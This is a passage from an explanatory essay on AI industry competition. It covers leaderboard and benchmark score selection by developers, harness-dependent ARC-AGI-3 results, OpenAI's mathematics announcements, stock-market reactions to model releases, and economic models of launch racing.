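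Chatbot Arena became one of the most popular of these leaderboards. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how it works. A user writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the more helpful one. The site converts the votes into scores like those of chess players:

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores should each win half the votes, while a model 100 points ahead should win 64 percent. Hiding the models' names keeps voters from favoring a brand. But *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that a developer can still tune a model to the formats and subjects that are popular on the site.

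Developers also had a simpler way to raise their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of preferred companies test several models privately and publish the score of only one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. The paper shows in theory that this practice violates the scoring method's assumption of an unbiased sample. In its simulations, testing just 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points. The paper's own private tests on the real site also produced large gains, even with models that were identical or only slightly different.

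The simulated gain of 100 points depends on how much the variants' scores vary. The best of 10 random draws is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65. If the variants were nearly identical and their scores differed by chance with a standard deviation of 10, picking the best would add only about 15 points.

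LMArena, the organization behind the site, replied that it had announced its policy on pre-release testing, that developers could submit as many models as they liked, and that new votes soon remove any bias from picking a lucky score. The last point holds if the variants are equally strong, because a lucky variant's score drifts back toward its true value as people keep voting. But if the variants really differ, the developer has used the site's voters to find out what they like and keeps the benefit, which companies that test only one model cannot get.

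The advantage becomes misleading when customers get a different variant from the one tested. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, took second place, but the downloadable version later ranked far lower. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, afterwards said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results.

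### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

A company can also change its score without changing the model. ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the puzzles that o3 attempted, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. Humans can solve all of them, and a model scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with humans. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the foundation tested it with two harnesses, which are the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers.

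The Standard harness is the same for every developer's model, and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost of each run:

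| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. Without it, even maximum effort leaves Astra more than 30 points behind.

OpenAI had argued for such settings before Astra existed. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains that the official harness threw away the private reasoning of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action, so the model had to work out each game afresh. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.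 OpenAI's customers can use the same settings, so testing with them is a reasonable way to measure what customers are buying.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented the 99.9 percent as proof that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. The figure then spread alongside Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison without explaining the difference. Astra improved on Sol by 55 points on the Standard harness, but the mixed comparison puts the gap at 92. The closest figure for Sol with OpenAI's settings is the 38.3 percent from July, which comes from a different set of games.

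Both of Astra's scores are accurate, but they suit different readers. Someone building a product on Astra wants to know how it performs with the features its developer provides. A manager at a rival company who wants to know how far behind it is should look at the Standard score, or test the company's own model with an equally good harness. The harness could change the comparison considerably. TNW reports that one built by Nvidia took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level.

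OpenAI's launch page quoted ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt, who called Astra a "meaningful step change". ARC Prize also said that the games are far simpler than the real world and that it was not claiming Astra is AGI.

Other figures on the launch page changed after publication; TNW, citing a Fortune investigation, counts five. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 to 2 percent and back. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had its FrontierMath score cut from 87.8 to 78 percent, then raised to 83. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Some of the edits favored Anthropic, and the hallucination rate returned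 to its worse value, so the evidence fits haste at least as well as manipulation. Either way, readers saw different rankings depending on when they visited the page.

### Mathematics from a model nobody can buy

Five days after Astra began to reach customers, OpenAI announced a better model. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claimed that an internal system had settled a roughly 90-year-old question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that fluid speeds in these equations can become infinite in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". OpenAI did not offer it as a product.

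On September 1, OpenAI heard a rumor that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In fact, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had been making progress on related equations. In response to the rumor, OpenAI put its new model to work on all the open prize problems, with up to 10,000 copies running at once, and had a proof after 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost $6 million to $10 million, based on OpenAI's prices for its best public model. Buckmaster told NPR that the announcement forced him to publish unfinished results of his own. He also suspects that OpenAI knew more about his approach than it admitted, which OpenAI denies.

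According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI said it would not claim the prize and had released the result to report on its AI's progress. The mathematician Terence Tao worried about companies using open problems this way. He argues in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* that these companies produce answers without the insight mathematicians need and seldom disclose the approaches that failed.

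Outsiders can check a mathematical proof without access to the model, which is unusual for an AI announcement. OpenAI supplied a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every logical step, but people still have to confirm that the code states the right problem. A correct proof also doesn't show when the model will go on sale or how well it does other work.

By late November, the status of OpenAI's results varied widely:

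- **Navier–Stokes.** The Lean code runs, and mathematicians broadly accept the result. A Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the code does not match the written proof, but Hansen thinks that the code does contain a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said that the problem had "apparently been settled" but promised an unhurried review. Its rules require at least two years in print first, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains.
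- **The October collection.** On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems or groups of results. It withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports, and corrected 14 more. A company representative said that about half of the results had come out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.
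- **Yang–Mills.** On October 26, OpenAI claimed to have proved that a theory underlying particle physics is mathematically sound, which is part of another prize problem. Five physicists whom OpenAI had convened accepted the proof on November 10 and published about a million lines of Lean code. They kept the 1,147-page written proof private and said that they did not fully understand it, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

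The mathematical physicist Peter Woit disputes the significance of the last of these. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, he points out that the official problem statement excludes this weak kind of existence proof unless it comes with further results, which OpenAI has not supplied. His objection is that the announcement claimed more than the Lean code proves, and it leaves open whether the code is correct.

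Selection matters here as it did on Chatbot Arena. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Unlike the companies that tested models privately, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had tried, so readers can at least see that the successes are a minority. In September it had claimed more than 100 solved problems without saying which they were, so nobody outside the company could have checked the claim.

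In mid-November, Mint still described the model behind the Yang–Mills proof as unreleased, but OpenAI's competitors had already learned what such a model could do. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that is probably the most famous of the prize problems. Two organizations that maintain Lean and its library certified the proof the next day. OpenAI's lead in public demonstrations had lasted less than eleven weeks, though Alpöge had been using AI for mathematics long before OpenAI's announcement and may well have attempted the proof anyway.

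## How investors and customers turn a result into a threat

A rival's launch can put pressure on a developer even when the developer's engineers learn nothing from it. The developer's shareholders, lenders and customers also see the launch, and they may act before the company has decided how to respond.

### From expected profits to the next funding round

A company's value depends on the profits investors expect it to make over many years. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 billion a year indefinitely and want an annual return of 10 percent. The company is then worth $100 billion. Now suppose a rival shows a model that might win over the company's customers, and investors see a 20 percent chance that the company's profits will halve. Expected profits fall to $9 billion a year and the company's value falls to $90 billion, even though no customer has left.

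A lower valuation hurts a company most when it needs money. Developers raise capital by selling new shares, and the lower the price, the more of the company its owners give up for the same sum. Investors' estimates of Anthropic's value fell by hundreds of billions of dollars in the weeks before its stock market listing in November 2026. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October, at between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on its finances, and at $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology companies, fell 6.4 percent on November 5.

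The listing and a private sale of shares together raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). To raise that much, the existing owners would give up about 5 percent of the company at a valuation of $2 trillion, and about 9 percent at $1.2 trillion. These revisions to the valuation followed news about Anthropic's finances and the wider market, but a rival's launch that changed expectations as much would have the same effect on the owners' share.

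A company's own launch can help it get better terms from investors. The Paypers, citing an anonymous source, reports that in October OpenAI was hurrying to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's listing, and told them that growth had accelerated since the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

Customers can cheaply test a rival's model on OpenRouter, a platform that routes requests to more than 400 models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) finds that the average OpenRouter account uses more than five models and that 70 percent of users buy from at least two providers. Some customers divide their work between providers, and others switch entirely. The delivery company DoorDash gives its hardest tasks to Anthropic's models and less demanding ones to Moonshot's, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів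 США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) notes that the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

Executives then have to answer investors who ask when the company will match the rival's model, and customers who ask for a lower price or a launch date.

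### How an event study isolates a reaction

Share prices move every day for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate how much of a movement a particular piece of news caused, economists use an event study, which compares the actual return with the one they would have expected on an ordinary day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The constant α is the share's average daily return when the market doesn't move, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a β of 1.5 tends to fall 1.5 percent when the market falls 1 percent. Researchers estimate both constants from the share's past returns, using a period that ends some weeks before the event so that rumors don't distort the estimates. They then add up the abnormal returns over several days, in case investors heard the news early or took time to understand it.

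Google's first showing of Bard, its answer to ChatGPT, is a simple example. In an advertisement, Bard credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, although another telescope had taken the first ones in 2004. After Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, 2023, Alphabet's shares fell 7.7 percent, reducing its market value by about $100 billion. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 1.1 percent that day. With an α of 0 and a β of 1.1, the market model predicts a fall of 1.2 percent, so the abnormal return was about −6.5 percent.

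That calculation removes the market's general decline but doesn't show which news investors reacted to. Microsoft had presented an AI version of its Bing search engine the day before, and Google gave a presentation in Paris on the 8th. Investors may therefore have been reacting partly to Microsoft's demonstration, which threatened Google's search business regardless of Bard's astronomy error.

### What 65 model releases did to share prices

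A single episode can't show how investors usually react to a new model. Borri and colleagues studied 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI between April 2024 and March 2026, and 36 by other developers. They estimated each American company's exposure by how closely its share price had followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter over the previous 13 weeks. Around each release, they compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth.

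The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the day of release to five trading days later. The figure in parentheses is the t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. Economists usually require a t-statistic of about 2 or more before they rule out chance.

| Adjustment | Five leading developers | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 (3.31) | 0.98 (2.60) |
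| Market model | 1.23 (2.12) | 0.71 (1.75) |
| Five factors | 0.75 (1.39) | 0.24 (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93 (1.80) | 0.25 (0.72) |

The five factors account for the market and for differences in company size, valuation, profitability and investment. Momentum accounts for the tendency of stocks that have recently done well to keep doing well. The reaction to the leading developers' releases is larger under every adjustment, but it shrinks by about half when all five factors and momentum are included, and the evidence that it differs from zero becomes weak.

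The estimates also don't measure what a release costs the developer's rivals. The gap widens whether exposed companies gain or unexposed ones lose. Few of these companies develop AI models either. AppLovin, which helps app makers advertise, has the highest exposure in the S&P 500, while the chip designer AMD has one of the lowest.

Timing also makes investors' reactions hard to measure. Prices began to diverge before the leading developers' releases, possibly because of leaks or previews. But investors took a week to react to DeepSeek's release of R1, so a window of one day before and after it would miss the whole sell-off. And no window can separate the effects of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which OpenAI and Google released on consecutive days in May 2024.

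An event study is also valid only if release dates are unrelated to whatever else is moving prices. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) states this assumption. It finds that yields on long-term US government bonds typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open-weight ones, but its results for shares are too noisy to support much of a conclusion. The assumption is doubtful in a race, because when a company launches in response to a rival, the market is still reacting to the rival's release.

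Even so, the estimated average gap of about 1 point is much smaller than Alphabet's fall after the Bard mistake. Most launches do not alarm investors much, and episodes like Bard became famous because they were unusual.

### Which companies lose value

On January 27, 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value, or nearly $600 billion. Nvidia makes chips for AI developers and doesn't compete with DeepSeek, but investors feared that developers would soon need fewer chips. DeepSeek's reported training costs were very low, and it charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output (a token is a word or part of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview.

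The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent the same day. With a β of 2, Nvidia's abnormal return would be −14 percent. This probably understates the reaction, because Nvidia made up more than 6 percent of the index and its own fall accounted for about 1 percentage point of the index's decline. Adjusting for the index's return therefore removes some of the effect being measured.

In early 2026, investors sold shares in companies whose work Anthropic's products might replace. At the end of January, Anthropic added tools for legal and other office work to Claude Cowork, an assistant that carries out tasks on a user's computer. On February 3, shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases, fell about 16 percent, and shares in the online legal service LegalZoom fell about 20 percent. IBM's shares fell about 13 percent on February 23, after Anthropic promoted Claude as a way to modernize programs in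 COBOL, an old programming language that many banks still depend on.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) finds that share prices around February 24 fell most at companies whose revenue was most directly threatened by faster modernization. Trading roughly doubled in both service vendors and the comparison group. Investors were paying attention to many companies but mostly selling those with the most to lose. The paper presents the analysis as exploratory, and it covers very few events.

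None of these companies was a frontier developer, but the sell-off mattered to OpenAI and Google. If investors thought Anthropic's software could take over work worth billions of dollars, they could ask why its competitors were not selling something similar.

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, directly hurt the valuations of other AI developers. Shares of the Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, fell 28 percent in a day, and those of MiniMax, also Chinese, fell 16 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Moonshot unveils AI model, fuelling tech rout*. International Business Times' *Moonshot AIs New Kimi K3 Model Sends Shockwaves Through Global Markets* reports that shares of SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 9 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded at the time, but the market analyst Tony Sycamore estimated that the launch took $314 billion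 off their combined valuations.

### Why R1 hurt chipmakers and Kimi K3 hurt other developers

Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, compares the two Chinese releases. The figures below are simple changes in price from January 24 to 27, 2025, and from July 15 to 17, 2026, with no adjustment for the market:

| Share or index | After R1 | After Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
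| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | not listed | −35.1% |

The indexes fell almost equally, but different companies took the largest losses. According to Taboga, R1 changed what investors believed about the cost of making a good model, so they sold shares in the companies that supply computing power. Kimi K3 was not especially cheap, since running a standard set of tests on it cost $2,437, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $640 for xAI's Grok 4.5. It mattered mainly because it showed that one more company could sell a model near the frontier, which was worst for developers with little else to sell.

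Taboga does not claim to show that the releases caused these movements. Both came during earnings season, and the second also coincided with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

The small losses of Alibaba and Tencent, which he also considers significant, are weaker evidence than they look, because both companies have large businesses besides developing AI models. If AI models accounted for 5 percent of a conglomerate's value and lost 35 percent, as Z.AI did, the whole company would fall by only 1.75 percent. Tencent fell 1.3 percent, so its AI business could have lost as much of its value as Z.AI did without anyone seeing it in the share price.

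Moonshot's own experience makes a stronger case for the importance of the surrounding business. Within days of launching Kimi K3, the company had more demand than its computers could serve, and it temporarily stopped taking new subscriptions. Taboga argues that a capable model is not a complete product without the capacity to serve it. Customers pay for a service that includes the software around the model, search and other tools, enough computing power to answer quickly, and contractual promises about security and reliability. Kimi K3 was also the slowest of the six models he compares, producing about 33 tokens a second against 73 for Anthropic's Fable 5.

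A newcomer can therefore frighten a competitor's investors much faster than it can take the competitor's customers. But Moonshot's limited capacity did not necessarily limit the use of Kimi K3, because Moonshot planned to release the model's weights openly. Other companies could then serve it too, although running a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would take a lot of computers.

Customers do eventually switch providers. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 64 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2025 and 23 percent in July 2026. Their traffic grew nearly fortyfold over the same period, from 0.34 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, but the market as a whole grew faster. Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use. Its customers probably include a disproportionate number of software developers, who switch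 more easily than most.

### Did investors overreact?

Executives might reasonably ignore a fall in the share price if they expected it to reverse, and several such falls did reverse. Alphabet's shares were back above their earlier price by mid-May 2023 and finished that year about 30 percent higher. Nvidia's shares had regained their old price by the end of June 2025. The company's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026, so the fear that cheap models would shrink demand for chips has proved wrong so far. Taboga attributes this to the Jevons paradox, in which making a resource more efficient to use increases total consumption of it.

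The pattern may have repeated after Kimi K3. Around the time of the sell-off, the chipmaker TSMC raised its 2026 investment plan to $60–64 billion, according to Kiến Thức's *Model AI Kimi K3 khiến ngành chip toàn cầu chao đảo* (2026). Anthropic went public four months later at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

A recovery does not prove that the original fall was a mistake, though. In the example of the company with a 20 percent chance of losing half its profits, a 10 percent fall is correct, even though the danger passes and the price recovers four times out of five. Showing that investors overreact would take many such episodes, and these few are a poor sample because they were chosen for their size.

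The recovery may also depend on how the company responds. After the Bard mistake, Google combined its AI laboratories and released better models. If it had done nothing, its share price in February 2023 might have turned out to be about right. According to InternetUA, American technology shares recovered from the R1 sell-off after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions of dollars. If faster development helps restore a share price, executives who see the price recover may conclude that hurrying works.

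The software companies are harder to judge because their customers often sign multi-year contracts, so even steady revenue through 2026 would not show that investors were wrong to worry. Z.AI was on track for $1 billion in annual revenue at the time of its fall, according to The Straits Times, but it had just stopped being the maker of the best open-weight model, which was much of its appeal.

### How spending commitments sustain the pace

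A contract for computing power can outlast a fall in the share price by years. In February 2026, Amazon planned to invest about $200 billion that year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion, mostly in data centers and the equipment inside them. OpenAI rents most of its computing power. Sam Altman said in November 2025 that the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, although Parekh later counted $750 billion.

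Executives have often defended such spending by arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow was the larger risk. The argument is more plausible for these two companies than for most of their competitors, because both have advertising profits to absorb a mistake and Alphabet can use spare computers for search, video and cloud customers.

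Anthropic has fewer resources to draw on. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU. At that rate, the $417 billion or more it owes suppliers equals nearly 13 years of revenue. Its revenue had grown by 1,300 percent in a year, so the amount owed will equal far fewer years of revenue if growth continues.

Fixed costs like these make it more expensive to delay a launch. Imagine a new model that will bring in $1.5 billion a month and needs computing power costing $1 billion a month. Rivals will overtake it on a certain date, so a month's delay means one month less of sales. The table shows the profit for that month in billions of dollars:

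| | Company can cancel the computing power | Company must pay for it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delay by a month | 0 | −1.0 |
| Cost of the delay | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The model is equally profitable in both cases if it launches on time, but the fixed contract triples the cost of an extra month of testing. In practice the difference is smaller, because a developer can use idle computers for research or rent them out. If it recovered $0.6 billion of the $1 billion, the delay would cost $0.9 billion. A developer whose existing models already fill its computers would lose even less, since delaying the new model would leave few of them idle.

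Investors may also have an interest in speed. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the $26 billion of shares that Anthropic sold privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Most of them make chips or rent out computing power, so they profit when AI developers expand, in addition to any gains on their Anthropic shares. Amodei has said that he would like the company to borrow as well at some point, and interest payments would be another cost that continues during a delay.

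Investors can also press companies to hold back. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, many came to doubt that returns would justify the industry's spending and debt, and the Nasdaq fell more than 11 percent between early October and November 19. Such doubts may well lead companies to order fewer data centers, but they do little to slow the launch of models that can run in existing ones, because showing revenue from those models is the quickest way to reassure investors.

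## How a rival's progress moves a launch date

Fixed costs make it expensive to postpone a launch, but during the delay testers may find a fault, and engineers may improve the model or make it cheaper to run. A careful company would keep postponing as long as another week of this work was worth more than it cost.

### What another week is worth

Suppose a finished model has a 12 percent chance of a serious fault that would cost the company $500 million after launch. The expected loss is $60 million. Each week of testing halves the remaining risk, so the first week is worth $30 million, the second $15 million, the third $7.5 million and the fourth $3.75 million. If a week's delay costs $3 million in sales, the company tests for four weeks.

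Suppose a rival has a comparable model. The rival has a 10 percent chance each week of launching first, which would cost the company $100 million. A week's delay now costs $13 million, and the company stops testing after two weeks. If a rumor raises the weekly chance to 30 percent, a delay costs $33 million a week and the company launches without testing, even though the model is just as likely to be faulty as before.

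Once the rival has launched, the company can no longer be first, so that part of the cost disappears. But the company may now be losing customers. If lost sales rise from $3 million to $8 million a week, it again tests for only two weeks. Companies can therefore hurry before a rival's launch to be first, and after it to avoid losing customers.

The same trade-off applies to quality. The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) assumes that a model gets better the longer a company works on it, and that the company that launches first gains an advantage. It finds that both companies launch earlier than would be best for society, partly because they do not bear all the harm that a premature product causes. A compulsory waiting period before launch makes the product worse, because companies race to announce it and stop improving it once they do. A minimum quality standard can avoid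 this. The result depends on that freeze, so a rule that let companies keep improving the model after announcing it might work better.

### Why similar technology encourages a race

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out when rivalry by itself makes companies launch too early. In their model, two companies each choose whether to launch in the first of two periods or wait for the second. Neither knows whether its own product is safe. Launching shows both companies whether that product is safe. If it is unsafe, the company that launched it pays for part of the harm and withdraws it. A company that waits can run a private test, which never fails a safe product but may pass an unsafe one.

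The two products tend to be safe or unsafe together, because developers build their models in similar ways. If only one company launches early and its product is safe, its first-mover advantage lets it keep more than half of the market after the other launches.

Choi and his co-authors call a situation a race to the bottom only when both companies launch early even though their combined profit would be highest if neither did.

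The simplest version has a perfect test, so the company learns nothing from a launch that it could not learn by waiting. Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion a period for a company that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs it $1 billion, and each product has a 56 percent chance of being unsafe. An early launch then loses $120 million on average in the first period. No real developer would knowingly accept such odds, but the same reasoning applies at lower risks. If an unsafe product cost $19 billion, early launches would lose money on average at any risk above 5 percent.

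A company might still accept the first-period loss if an early launch let it keep 80 percent of the market later instead of 50 percent. The larger share helps only when both products turn out to be safe, since otherwise at least one company has nothing to sell. The table shows what a company gains or loses by launching early instead of waiting:

| Correlation between the products' safety | Chance that both are safe | If the rival waits | If the rival launches early | Outcome |
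|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 19% | −$62 million | −$2 million | Both wait |
| 0.5 | 32% | −$25 million | +$35 million | Both wait, or both launch early |
| 1 (identical) | 44% | +$12 million | +$72 million | Both launch early |

Each product's risk is the same in all three rows. Similar technology makes racing more likely because a company with a safe product more often faces a competitor whose product is also safe, which is when a head start is profitable. When the products are identical, each company launches early whatever the other does, and each earns $60 million less than if both had waited.

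### Racing for fear of missing out

With a correlation of 0.5, each company earns $282 million over the two periods if both wait and $222 million if both launch early. A company that waits while its rival launches early earns only $187 million. Waiting together and launching early together are both equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the worse one a "FOMO-driven race to the bottom", after the fear of missing out. The two equilibria differ only in the companies' expectations, since the technology and the market are the same in both.

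Launching early is more attractive when the rival does it too because the companies then split both the market and the expected loss. The model assumes that a company with half the customers loses half as much if its product is unsafe. This is reasonable for harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad medical advice, but less so if one criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, since the developer might owe the full damages however small its market share. If each company had to pay the full $1 billion, it would lose $340 million in the first period by launching alongside the rival, instead of $60 million. Neither company would then join a race in any row of the table.

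### When companies launch too late

Tests miss things, so a company can learn from a launch what it could not learn from its own testing. If the products are similar, each company can also learn from the other's launch, which creates a temptation to let the rival go first.

Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 60 percent chance of being unsafe. The private test catches 80 percent of unsafe products, and a first mover keeps 60 percent of the market. Each company earns $100 million if both launch early and $92 million if both wait. If only one launches early, it earns $40 million and the other earns $160 million. Both therefore wait, although each would earn more if both launched early.

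Choi and colleagues find three regimes as the probability of an unsafe product rises. If liability equals one period's profit, both periods count equally and a first mover keeps 80 percent of the market, the boundaries are as follows:

- From 50 to about 62 percent, a race to the bottom can occur.
- From 62 to about 73 percent, there can be too few early launches.
- Above 73 percent, both companies wait whether or not they compete, so rivalry changes nothing.

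Below 50 percent, launching early is profitable even within a single period, and the companies would choose it even if they decided together. If a first mover keeps only 60 percent of the market, the racing regime ends at about 55 percent instead of 62.

These ranges show where each problem can occur. Whether it does depends on how good the tests are and how similar the products are. The ranges also assume that when racing and waiting are both equilibria, companies avoid racing, the worse outcome. If companies can't count on each other to wait, races driven by fear of missing out can also occur in the middle range.

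"Too few" refers to the companies' profits. An early launch is also an experiment on the public. When the potential harm to society is large, the paper generally finds that people are best off if neither company launches early. The companies' reluctance to go first may then protect everyone else.

Making companies pay for harm helps, but it doesn't reliably prevent a race. Suppose customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit. A company without competitors would then choose the best launch date for society if it had to pay for a quarter of the total harm. With two companies, the same rule makes their joint interest match society's, but each can still gain by launching first. Better tests don't reliably prevent a race either. They make waiting more profitable for the two companies together, but give each less reason to let the other launch first.

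### Google after ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot before ChatGPT existed. It presented LaMDA, a conversational language model, in May 2021, and from August 2022 it let a limited number of people try it in a restricted app. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two LaMDA researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public release and that executives had refused because the system did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

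OpenAI launched ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. CNBC reported that Google's managers told staff at a December meeting that the company had more to lose than a start-up if its chatbot made things up. But on February 6, 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch, Google announced Bard, which ran on a smaller version of LaMDA. It opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21. In April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind.

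These dates all come from Google's public announcements, but the well-known "code red" comes from press reports. The New York Times reported in December 2022 that management had declared a code red and that Sundar Pichai had redirected several teams. In January 2023 it reported plans for more than 20 new products and a faster way to approve them. Pichai's statement in March 2023 that he had not issued a code red himself, though others at the company might have used the phrase in emails, casts doubt on the label but little doubt on the reorganization.

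ChatGPT probably made it riskier for Google to wait, because people might start asking a chatbot questions they would otherwise have typed into Google. It probably also reduced the risk of launching, since millions of people had shown that they would put up with a chatbot that made mistakes. Pichai said in 2025 that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched its own chatbot a few months later. If he is right, ChatGPT moved the launch date by only months, although an executive has an obvious reason to say that his company was nearly ready.

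### OpenAI's code red

Three years later, OpenAI came under pressure when Google launched Gemini 3 on November 18, 2025. In early December, news organizations reported that Sam Altman had declared a "code red" in a memo and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. The company postponed work on advertising and other projects. It launched GPT-5.2 on December 11, which was 23 days after Gemini 3 and 29 days after its own GPT-5.1.

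OpenAI confirmed the code red, but whether it changed GPT-5.2's launch date remains uncertain. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* cites insiders as saying that the company sped up development in response to Gemini 3. The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed people, reported that executives overruled employees who had asked for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the extra resources had helped with the release but were not the reason it came out that week.

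Altman said on launch day that Gemini 3 had affected OpenAI's internal measures "less than feared", according to Storyboard18. This does not contradict the insiders, because OpenAI could have moved the date out of a fear that turned out to be exaggerated.

Twenty-three days is far too short to train a frontier model from scratch, so OpenAI must have finished and released one that was already well advanced. The short gap after GPT-5.1 is not strong evidence of haste either, because launches a month or two apart soon became normal without any declared emergency. Amar Ujala lists further OpenAI models in February, March and April 2026.

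The two episodes suggest that a rival's progress moves a launch date most when a company has a nearly finished model. OpenAI already sold a chatbot and could replace the model inside it. Google had to turn a research system into a product and persuade its managers to accept the risk, which took almost four months.

### Are launches on the same day a coincidence?

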